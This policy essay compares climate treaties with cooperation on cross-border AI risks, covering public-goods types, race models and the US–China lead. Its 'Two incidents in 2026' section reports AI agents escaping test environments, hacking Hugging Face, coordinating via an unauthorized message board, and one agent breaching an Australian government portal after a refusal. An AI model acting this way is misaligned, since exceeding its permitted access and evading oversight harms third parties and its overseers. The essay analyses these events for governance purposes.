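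The COP31 conference in Turkey shows how hard this damage is to measure. It ended on November 22, 2026, without agreement on its main text. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on funding, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Nuttall counts the US absence among the causes (*War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which threatened to walk out, and say many developing countries would have accepted the draft (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026).

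The governments that rejected the COP31 text wanted a stronger one, so the collapse of the talks is poor evidence that American absence had lowered everyone's ambition. The Straits Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* (2026) reports that some observers saw the refusal to accept a weak deal as a hopeful sign. Around 80 countries also agreed, outside the formal talks, to aim to meet 35% of their energy use with electricity by 2035.

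The case that American absence did harm is therefore stronger for Kyoto than for Paris. For Kyoto, the concessions are on record, and so is the reason a few countries could demand them. Paris was already in force when the United States left, so no country gained a veto. The effects of the departure on ambition and funding are hard to separate from those of wars, elections and energy prices.

### American emissions outside the treaties

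A country can cut its emissions without joining a treaty, but the United States does not appear to have done so at first. Inside Climate News reports that emissions within the United States rose by 17% between 1990 and 2008, or by 25% after counting trade. The country's Kyoto target would have required a 7% cut.

But the forecast that Böhringer and Vogt used predicted that American emissions would rise by 34% between 1990 and 2010 without the treaty. By 2008, before most of the effects of the financial crisis, they had risen by half that much. They then fell for much of the next decade, although the country had no Kyoto target, mainly because power companies replaced coal with cheaper natural gas and later with wind and solar power. By August 2020, three months before the first exit from Paris took effect, the Grantham Research Institute's *The economic case for the United States to remain*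 (2020) judged that falling technology costs had made the American targets easier to reach. A coalition of American states, cities and companies had also pledged to keep working toward the Paris goals.

The same gap between membership and behavior exists with other treaties. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, but its own laws largely match it. It also treats most of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as binding customary law, though it is not a party. Canada, by contrast, was a party to Kyoto but was not on course to meet its target.

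The damage from American absence is the difference between what the country did and what it would have done as a member, which may be much smaller than its full promised emissions cut. Market prices and state laws can partly make up for a missing emissions target. They do less to replace climate funding for poorer countries, which American states and companies have no duty to provide.

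## Which cross-border AI risks behave like greenhouse gas emissions?

In the coalition model, only the total cut in emissions matters, so a cut in one country can replace a cut in another. Few cross-border AI risks work this way. For some, one careless developer can undo everyone else's work, while for others a single success protects everyone. How much it matters that the United States is absent from an agreement therefore depends on the risk.

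### Four ways that efforts combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person or country contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some goods depend on the smallest contribution and others on the largest. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, adds several more rules, including one with a threshold. Barrett (2007) built much of his book *Why Cooperate?* around such differences. Four types matter most here:

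- Total effort: every contribution adds to the result, as with cuts in emissions.
- Weakest link: the smallest contribution determines the result. Polio is an example, because the world can't eradicate it while one country still has the virus.
- Single best effort: the largest contribution determines the result. If one country diverts an asteroid, every country is safe.
- Threshold: nobody benefits until the contributions together pass a certain amount, as with an early-warning system for tsunamis.

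Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, and the threshold is 12. The table shows what happens when one of them stops.

| | Total effort | Weakest link | Single best effort | Threshold of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three contribute | 15 | 2 | 8 | Reached |
| The country giving 8 stops | 7 | 0 | 5 | Missed |
| The country giving 2 stops | 13 | 0 | 8 | Reached |

The temptation to free ride also differs. In a weakest-link problem, a country that gives 3 units when two others each give 5 cuts its own protection from 5 to 3, and nobody can make up the difference. Hirshleifer found that countries fall short of the ideal by much less in this case than when efforts add up. They fall short by more when only the best effort counts, because each can hope that another will make it. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*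 (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions.

Weakest-link problems are still hard when countries differ. Sandler expects good results if all countries have similar wealth and preferences, but a poor country may be unable to do its part. Richer countries then have to help it, and each can leave the helping to the others. Inequality makes a best-effort good easier to provide, because one rich country may have enough at stake to pay for it alone. Jonathan Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of *Why Cooperate?* adds that such a country would still prefer someone else to pay.

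Emissions are close to a pure case of total effort. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, so a climate treaty can work without them. It can also achieve something without a large emitter, as the Paris Agreement does without the United States. Climate tipping points add a threshold effect, but every tonne contributes equally to reaching one.

### Misuse of openly released models

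A developer that keeps a model on its own computers and lets customers send it requests can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users. The developer can instead publish the trained model, so that anyone can copy it, run it and try to remove its safeguards. Once others have copied the model, the developer can't recall those copies.

Misuse of published models is the clearest weakest-link risk in AI. Suppose six developers have models that could give real help with building a biological weapon. If five keep their models behind safeguards and the sixth publishes its model, a terrorist group anywhere in the world can use it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect the open release of highly capable models to "drastically increase" large-scale risks from malicious actors. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an eventual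 international halt to frontier development.

Restraint by the United States alone would not contain this risk, nor would restraint by every other country without it, because a developer in any remaining country could still publish. But while eradicating polio requires every country to cooperate, containing this risk requires only the states that host a developer with a sufficiently capable model. Their number will grow if such models become cheaper to build.

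The main dispute is over how well societies can defend themselves. Some people favor "defensive acceleration", or heavy investment in technologies that protect against attack. If defenses improve as fast as the models do, the most permissive developer matters less, and the damage depends more on how much effort goes into defense. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Their argument is weaker for software, where a defender can release a fix within days. An attacker also needs materials and practical skill, so governments can intervene at points other than the model. The weakest-link label therefore fits best where a model supplies the one thing an attacker lacks and no good defense exists.

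### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against its developer's intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. If a single uncontrolled system could do worldwide damage, the least careful developer would determine how safe everyone is. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues on this reasoning that even a joint international project would need a ban everywhere else, because otherwise its members would not have the time they need.

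A hypothetical example shows why the weakest-link label is only partly right. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If one of the ten is careless and has a 20% chance instead, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 26.9%.

| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nine developers at 1%, one at 20% | 26.9% |
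| The nine careful developers remove their risk entirely | 20.0% |
| The careless developer becomes as careful as the others | 9.6% |

The careless developer matters most, but the other nine can still lower the risk by about seven points. If all ten are equally careful, the same improvement by any of them lowers the risk by the same amount, as with emissions cuts. Loss of control therefore resembles emissions when developers are similarly careful, but it resembles polio when one is much less careful than the rest.

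Economists call a good of this mixed kind a "weaker-link" good because the smallest contribution matters most, but the others matter too. According to *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), countries can build self-enforcing arrangements for weaker-link goods that leave some of them better off and none worse off. That is more encouraging than the coalition model, but the analysis starts by assuming that countries are identical, and the countries that matter for frontier AI differ greatly.

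Others could argue that loss of control is a best-effort problem. If one developer found a reliable way to control very capable systems and the rest adopted it, the best laboratory would matter more than the worst. Some people want a single national project to build such systems first and then control what others build. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high under an American project of this kind and low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are judgments based on their belief that nobody yet knows how to steer such systems.

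The likelihood of the worst outcomes is also disputed. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told Reuters in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. His statement describes a gap in knowledge and gives no probability.

Many proposals for reducing this risk ask developers to refrain from something, such as training a model before they can control it. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states ought not to do. Restraint requires less money than a vaccination campaign and no technical capacity, so a poor country can manage it as well as a rich one. The difficulty is securing restraint from the few countries that could go ahead and want to.

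### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) built by OpenAI escaped the company's test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the UN panel's account, which the Center on International Cooperation cites.

The July incident harmed another company, but an earlier one, which became public only in September, harmed another state. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was refused information it sought and then gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal with statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard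 Marles called the material "not particularly sensitive" and said this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to the Australian government's systems.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the access on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a department's general address. Australia's security agencies had not noticed it. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them later that month. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and opened an inquiry that would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". It later apologized and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

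Both incidents were far smaller than the disasters that worry Bengio or Barnett and Scher, and they are weak evidence of how likely those disasters are. They are better evidence of who the weakest link might be. OpenAI is one of the world's leading developers and has a testing agreement with the American government, so a loss of control need not start with an obscure or reckless company.

The Australian case also shows how much a foreign government can depend on a developer's willingness to report. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, calls the incident an early real-world example of the governance challenges of advanced AI. It covers reporting obligations, criminal law and international approaches as well as Australia's defenses. A duty to report could have avoided most of the twelve-week delay,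 though it would not have stopped the agent.

Reporting might be a threshold good, since Sandler puts early-warning systems in that class. A network for sharing reports of AI incidents would reveal few patterns if only small developers took part, so it would not be of much use without the large American companies. Reporting fits the class only loosely, however, because even one prompt warning would have helped Australia.

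### Cyberattacks

AI-enabled cyberattacks pose more than one type of problem, because stopping attackers, protecting networks and making repairs each depend on governments' efforts in a different way. The number of attackers depends on the total effort of all governments. Each government that arrests criminals who use AI to break into systems reduces the number of attacks on everyone, much as each government that closes a coal plant reduces emissions. This is probably the closest parallel to greenhouse gases among the AI risks, although attackers choose particular targets, while carbon dioxide emissions affect the whole climate.

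Securing connected networks is closer to a weakest-link problem, since an attacker can enter through the least protected member. Sandler lists the integrity of a global network as an example. Repairs to widely used software depend on the single best effort, because one team can find and fix a flaw for every user.

The United States can supply such repairs without signing an international agreement. According to Tanner and colleagues, Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which will coordinate voluntary work with industry to find and repair vulnerabilities. Foreign users of the same software benefit too, but only once they install the repair, so the slowest remain exposed.

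Much of cyber defense protects only the country that undertakes it, so it is not a public good. When Australia moved its health statistics to a more secure system, for example, it protected only itself. A country can do much to protect itself from cyberattacks without help from others, but it cannot remove carbon dioxide from only its own air. Countries therefore depend less on a treaty for cyber defense than they do for climate change.

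The same is true of many harms from ordinary AI products. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer detection systems that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because developers trained them on data from richer ones. An importing government can test or ban such a product without help from the country that made it. Many governments lack the staff to do so, but they need expertise and funding more than the exporting country's signature on a safety agreement.

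### Safety research that anyone can copy

A published safety method remains just as useful to one laboratory when a hundred others adopt it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of interpretability, research into how a model arrives at its outputs. The paper notes that companies may protect such knowledge for a while, but it eventually influences practice across the field.

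Research of this kind is mostly a best-effort good, because the best available method matters more than the average one. Blomquist and colleagues also use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they provide a public good whatever others do. The United States is an obvious candidate. As long as American laboratories publish their methods, other countries lose little in this area when the United States declines to sign a declaration.

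However, safety methods may not be published. Some also make models more capable, and some require very capable models to develop, so a government may prefer to keep them from its rivals even though sharing them would make everyone's systems safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers these risks and concludes that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

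Research can also be cumulative, with many small results leading to one useful method. Progress then depends more on total effort than on the best single effort. Even if one excellent laboratory discovers how to control a model, the method reduces risk only from the developers that use it. Every developer has to apply it, so the weakest-link problem returns.

### How much of the harm stays at home?

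A state has less reason to free ride when it would suffer more of the harm itself. In the earlier climate example, a country that cut its emissions received only $3 of every $100 in benefits. The home state of a frontier developer might bear a much larger share of the losses from AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI disaster would cost the world $40 trillion and that a safety measure reduces its probability by one percentage point. The expected gain to the world is 1% of $40 trillion, or $400 billion. A state that would bear a quarter of the loss gains $100 billion.

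| Cost of the measure to the state | Net gain to the state | Net gain to the world | What the state does on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $40 billion | $340 billion | Acts |
| $150 billion | −$50 billion | $250 billion | Refuses |

If the measure costs $60 billion, the state acts without any agreement, and other countries are protected for free. If it costs $150 billion, the state refuses, although the world would gain. The state would have to bear at least 37.5% of the loss to break even. Other countries would gain $300 billion from the measure, so they could cover the state's $50 billion shortfall and still be far better off, if they could agree on who pays.

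The result depends on how much the government believes the measure would lower the risk. If its officials think the reduction is only a tenth of a percentage point, they expect a gain of $10 billion for their own country and $40 billion for the world. They would then refuse the measure at a cost of $60 billion, and by their own estimate the world would be better off without it. Their refusal would reflect a disagreement about facts, not free riding. This explanation fits the Trump administration's public statements better, since Trump has called the existential threat a hoax.

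The state's decision also depends on what other countries do. If a foreign developer creates the same danger and halves the benefit, the state gains only $50 billion and refuses to spend $60 billion, even though the world would still gain $200 billion. An agreement that restrained the foreign developer could restore the missing half. The calculation also leaves out anything the state might gain by developing a more capable model first, which would make restraint more expensive.

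Nobody knows what share of a real disaster the United States would bear, and it surely varies with the risk. A U.S. government that took seriously the risk of a system escaping all human control and threatening everyone could justify very expensive precautions by the losses to Americans alone. In the Australian case, by contrast, Australia had to secure the data and hold the inquiry, and the United States as a country lost almost nothing. Free riding may therefore be a bigger obstacle to preventing moderate harms abroad than to preventing the worst catastrophes, where the obstacle is more often disbelief.

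Companies make most of the decisions about testing and release, and they bear a smaller share of the harm than their home state does. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture all of the benefits. Even a government acting only in the national interest would therefore have reason to demand more care than its companies choose on their own.

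### Climate and AI side by side

The way efforts combine is only one of the differences between the two problems. The table compares six others.

| | Climate | AI | Effect on cooperation over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of main actors | China and the United States produced 42% of carbon dioxide in 2015 | The same two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters | Easier |
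| Delay before harm | Mostly decades | Days or months for some incidents, unknown for catastrophes | Easier in some ways, harder in others |
| Ease of measurement | Governments can estimate emissions from fuel use | There is no agreed unit of risk | Harder |
| Reversibility | Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Developers can shut down a model they host but can't recall a published one | Easier for hosted models, harder for published ones |
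| Cost of restraint | Replacing much of the energy system | Small for testing, potentially very large for a halt | Easier for testing, harder for a halt |
| Advantage from being first | Limited, mainly in clean technology | Possibly large, both commercial and military | Harder |

The most helpful difference from emissions is that frontier AI has few main actors. Sandler reports that countries fall further short of the ideal amount of a public good as the number of contributors grows. Two governments could settle most questions about frontier AI between themselves, which would be impossible for emissions. But either can also block a settlement, and smaller countries have little to offer in its place.

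A short delay helps because the leaders who adopt a precaution may still be in office when it brings benefits, but it also leaves less time to write rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Dickinson describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have it.

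A more basic problem is that governments have no common unit for measuring the chance that a model escapes control. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country, so governments can compare promises and results on emissions. For AI, Dickinson notes that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. Governments can count chips and data centers, but these counts measure the capacity to build models, not how dangerous the models are. Even a government that kept its word would find that hard to prove, which is why so many proposals start with verification.

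The cost of restraint depends on what an agreement requires. Testing a model before release costs a frontier developer little compared with training it, whereas closing a coal plant means building something else to generate the power. If an agreement required only testing and incident reports, cost would be a weaker reason to stay out than it was with Kyoto. Countries would have more reason to stay out of an agreement to halt frontier development, because they would give up the income from better models and any lead over their rivals.

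A lead over rivals in AI has no close equivalent in climate policy. A country that ignores its emissions target saves money, but it doesn't gain power over the countries that meet theirs. If a government believes that the first country to build a much more capable model will gain that kind of power, it would still have a reason to refuse restraint even if it bore all the expected harm.

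## Does the leading AI state gain by staying out?

A government may refuse restraint because it wants to free ride while other countries hold back, or because it fears that its own restraint would let a rival take the lead. The result looks the same, but different offers would change the government's mind in each case.

### How a racer differs from a free rider

A free rider wants every other country to join an agreement, while a racer cares mostly about whether its closest rival joins. If the United States is racing, it is no better off when Finland and Kenya promise to test frontier models, because neither country was about to overtake it.

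Free riders and racers also lose different things by contributing. A free rider that does its share loses what it spends, so a payment that covers the cost can persuade it to contribute. A racer that holds back alone may lose its lead and any commercial or military power that comes with it, and no one can easily compensate it for that loss.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. Each state that does so gives up 3, and its restraint gives both states a benefit of 2. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

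| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains its developers, A gets 2 by doing nothing and 1 by restraining its own. If B does nothing, A gets 0 by also doing nothing and −1 by restraining its developers alone. Each state does better without restraint whatever the other does, so both have an incentive to free ride, and they end up with 0 each when they could have had 1 each.

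Now suppose both governments think a race is dangerous, so they value joint restraint more than winning. This swaps the payoffs of 1 and 2 and changes nothing else.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to restrain its developers if B does the same, and to race if B races. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both states restrain their developers and one where both race. With these numbers, A should restrain its developers if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

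The two games also call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would refuse even if it were certain that B would hold back, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 1 for refusing. In the assurance game, A would hold back if it had good evidence that B was doing the same, so inspections could be enough without a penalty or payment.

A race can take either form. A government that values dominance more than shared safety is in a prisoner's dilemma with its rival, even though it is racing rather than free riding. The White House's talk of global dominance suggests that it has this preference, if officials mean it literally. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. This behavior alone does not show which form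 the race takes, because two ambitious governments would act this way, as would two frightened ones that cannot check on each other.

### A race between developers

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It assumes that several teams, which could be companies or states, are trying to build the first very powerful AI.

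- Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's level of safety is also its chance of success. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
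- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 minus their "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

How careful the leader can be depends on the size of its lead. Suppose that all teams know each other's capability, that enmity is 1, and that the leader is 0.4 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could win by going just below 0.3, which would give it nearly a 30% chance of success instead of the 0 it gets by losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4. The second team could then draw level only by taking no precautions at all, so it has nothing to gain by cutting them. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

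In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is a full point ahead takes every precaution. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where capability varies between 0 and 2, so it can matter up to twice as much as precautions. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

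| What each team knows about capability | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every row. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China, so the real race is closer to the case with many teams.

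More surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take fewer precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. This could worry supporters of an agreement, since inspectors might reveal how advanced each side is. But the teams in the model cannot observe each other's precautions or make promises about them. An agreement that let them do so would change those conditions, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and trust-building as ways to escape the race.

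The model is very simple, with one winner, one moment of choice and a disaster that depends only on the winner's precautions. Real developers release a series of AI systems and can change course between releases. The link between a narrow lead and weak precautions doesn't depend much on these details, but the model's percentages do.

### When would a leader join?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series on AI chips that could prove to outsiders how their owners use them, model an agreement between two powers. They ask when each power would keep to the agreement, and then apply the same reasoning to whether it would join. The model has four terms:

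- U(C) is the value of an agreement that both sides keep. It is set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, a government values winning half as much again as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the probability of winning for a state that breaks the agreement first. For a state deciding whether to join, it is the chance of winning outside the agreement.

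A state that races gets a payoff of 0 if it loses or if a catastrophe occurs. Its expected payoff from racing is therefore U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), where U(W) is the payoff from winning, P(doom) is the probability of catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability of winning if it races. The state joins the agreement if this is below 1, the payoff from joining.

A leader might value winning at 1.5 and have an 80% chance of it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.96, which is less than the value of 1 for joining, so the leader joins. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, so the leader stays out. Its choice changes at about 17%. The table gives the value of racing for other cases, with winning still worth 1.5.

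| Chance of catastrophe | 60% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning | 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Two governments with the same interests and the same lead can therefore make opposite choices if one puts the danger at 10% and the other at 20%. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would put it at zero, which would make racing worth 1.2.

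The size of the risk is very uncertain. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk must be higher without coordination, and use 10%. With that figure and a prize of 1.5, a state joins only if its chance of winning is below 74%. They add that even a leader with an 80% chance might join on plausible assumptions, but the danger would have to be greater or the prize smaller than in their example. If winning were worth 1.3, for instance, racing would be worth 0.94 to that leader.

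At the other extreme, a leader that is certain to win should still join if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. If U(W) is 1.5, the threshold is one third. The paper gives the threshold as 1/U(W), but that does not follow from its formula.

The weaker state has much more to gain from an agreement. If it has a 20% chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth only 0.27 to it, so it has room to make concessions. If it transferred 0.1 of its benefit to the leader, joining would be worth 1.1 to the leader and 0.9 to the weaker state, and both would prefer that to racing.

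Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the leader's choice. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an AI that nobody controls. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, racing at a 20% risk is worth 1.008, and the leader stays out. The model also assumes that the agreement removes all the danger. If a 5% chance of catastrophe remained, joining would be worth 0.95, slightly less than the 0.96 from racing.

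In this model, "joining" means that an agreement binds both the United States and China. China is outside the Call for Control and the Paris Call, so the model can't show that the United States was wrong to decline them.

### Would American restraint let China overtake?

The leader's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

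Other measures suggest that the lead is shrinking. Stanford University's yearly AI Index found in April that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap was about 3% by October.

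The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, and how it compared with the leading American models depended on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi did so in none.

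China is thus close enough to overtake American AI companies if they paused. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide halt, but they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also accept that their proposal would give up the American lead. Supporters and opponents of restraint therefore largely agree that a unilateral pause would let China catch up.

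The claim is a much weaker argument against the testing and incident reports in the autumn 2026 texts. If tests delay every American release by a month while developers keep working on the next model, the lead shrinks by one month in total, not one month per model. The delays would add up only if developers had to finish testing a model before using it to help build its successor. With two models a year, that rule would eliminate a seven-month lead in three and a half years, if nothing else changed and China adopted no similar rule.

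### Chips and copied answers

The United States can protect its lead without refusing safety commitments. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses access to those chips overseas entirely, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

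Z.AI's delay is also partly due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. According to an American official, Washington considers distillation the main reason that the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

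To the extent that the American official is right, catching up is easier than overtaking, because a company that trains its models on the answers of American models gains little from them once its own are as good. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on this method, called distillation, could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. In that case, an American slowdown would also slow some Chinese developers, though nobody knows by how much.

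In the entry model, if chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the value of racing at a 20% risk of catastrophe rises from 0.96 to 1.08, and the leader no longer wants to join. Controls could protect the United States while it takes precautions, but they also make an agreement with China look less necessary.

### Would China hold back too?

Chinese leaders say they want to cooperate on AI safety. At talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

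China's call for cooperation is weak evidence of what it would do. A trailing country benefits from the leader's restraint whether or not it plans to hold back itself, so it would call for cooperation in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The offer could still be sincere, because the weaker state in the entry model prefers an agreement by a wide margin.

The United States and China have made small deals. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither deal stops either country from building a more capable model, so neither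 tests whether China would give up a chance to take the lead. A limit that inspectors could check would be a better test, but the United States can't run that test unless it is willing to accept the same limit.

### Can the leader best afford to slow down?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the American lead. They argue that if the nearest competitor is months behind, the leader can spend some of that time on safety and still finish first. In the race model, the leader's precautions increase with its lead, which supports this view.

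The model also suggests that the United States has more time for safety work than any single American company. A company's time depends on its lead over the next competitor, which is probably another American company and may be only weeks behind. If the government required the same precautions of all of them, no American developer would lose ground to another, and they could use the longer lead over China for safety work.

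The usual reply is that the lead may be too short to be of much use. At the pace the UN panel reported, the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles only once or twice during a seven-month lead. The lead over models that anyone can download is even shorter. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that the best of these, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind since January 2026. Britain's testing institute estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

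It is also hard to know how long the lead is. The American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring and found it about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, whereas DeepSeek chose which tests to report. Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found that downloadable models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones.

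These comparisons cover released models, so they miss anything a laboratory keeps for its own use. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead among their open research questions. Overestimating that lead could cause a government to lose it. A government that believed it was eight months ahead might approve a four-month pause for safety work, and if its true lead were two months, it would be behind by the end of the pause.

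But the same uncertainty weakens the case for racing, because a government that cannot measure its lead cannot be confident of an 80% chance of winning. If the true chance is 60%, racing at a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth 0.81, and the leader should join. It would also have less bargaining power, because it would do better to accept any terms worth more than 0.81, while a leader with an 80% chance can insist on more than 1.08. If the gap with China is closing as quickly as some of the 2026 figures suggest, the United States could get better terms now than by waiting.

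## What can an agreement achieve without the leading developers' home country?

Until the United States accepts terms, other governments can act only within their own jurisdictions, and most frontier development takes place in the United States. But American developers also want European customers and need chips made in other countries, which gives other governments some leverage.

### How a partial agreement loses its effect

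A government can give orders to a company that has staff, machines or customers in its territory, and an international agreement only combines the authority its members already have. If Norway and Finland agree that developers must test their models before release, a company in San Francisco has no duty to comply unless it does business in one of those two countries, and then the two governments can restrict only that business.

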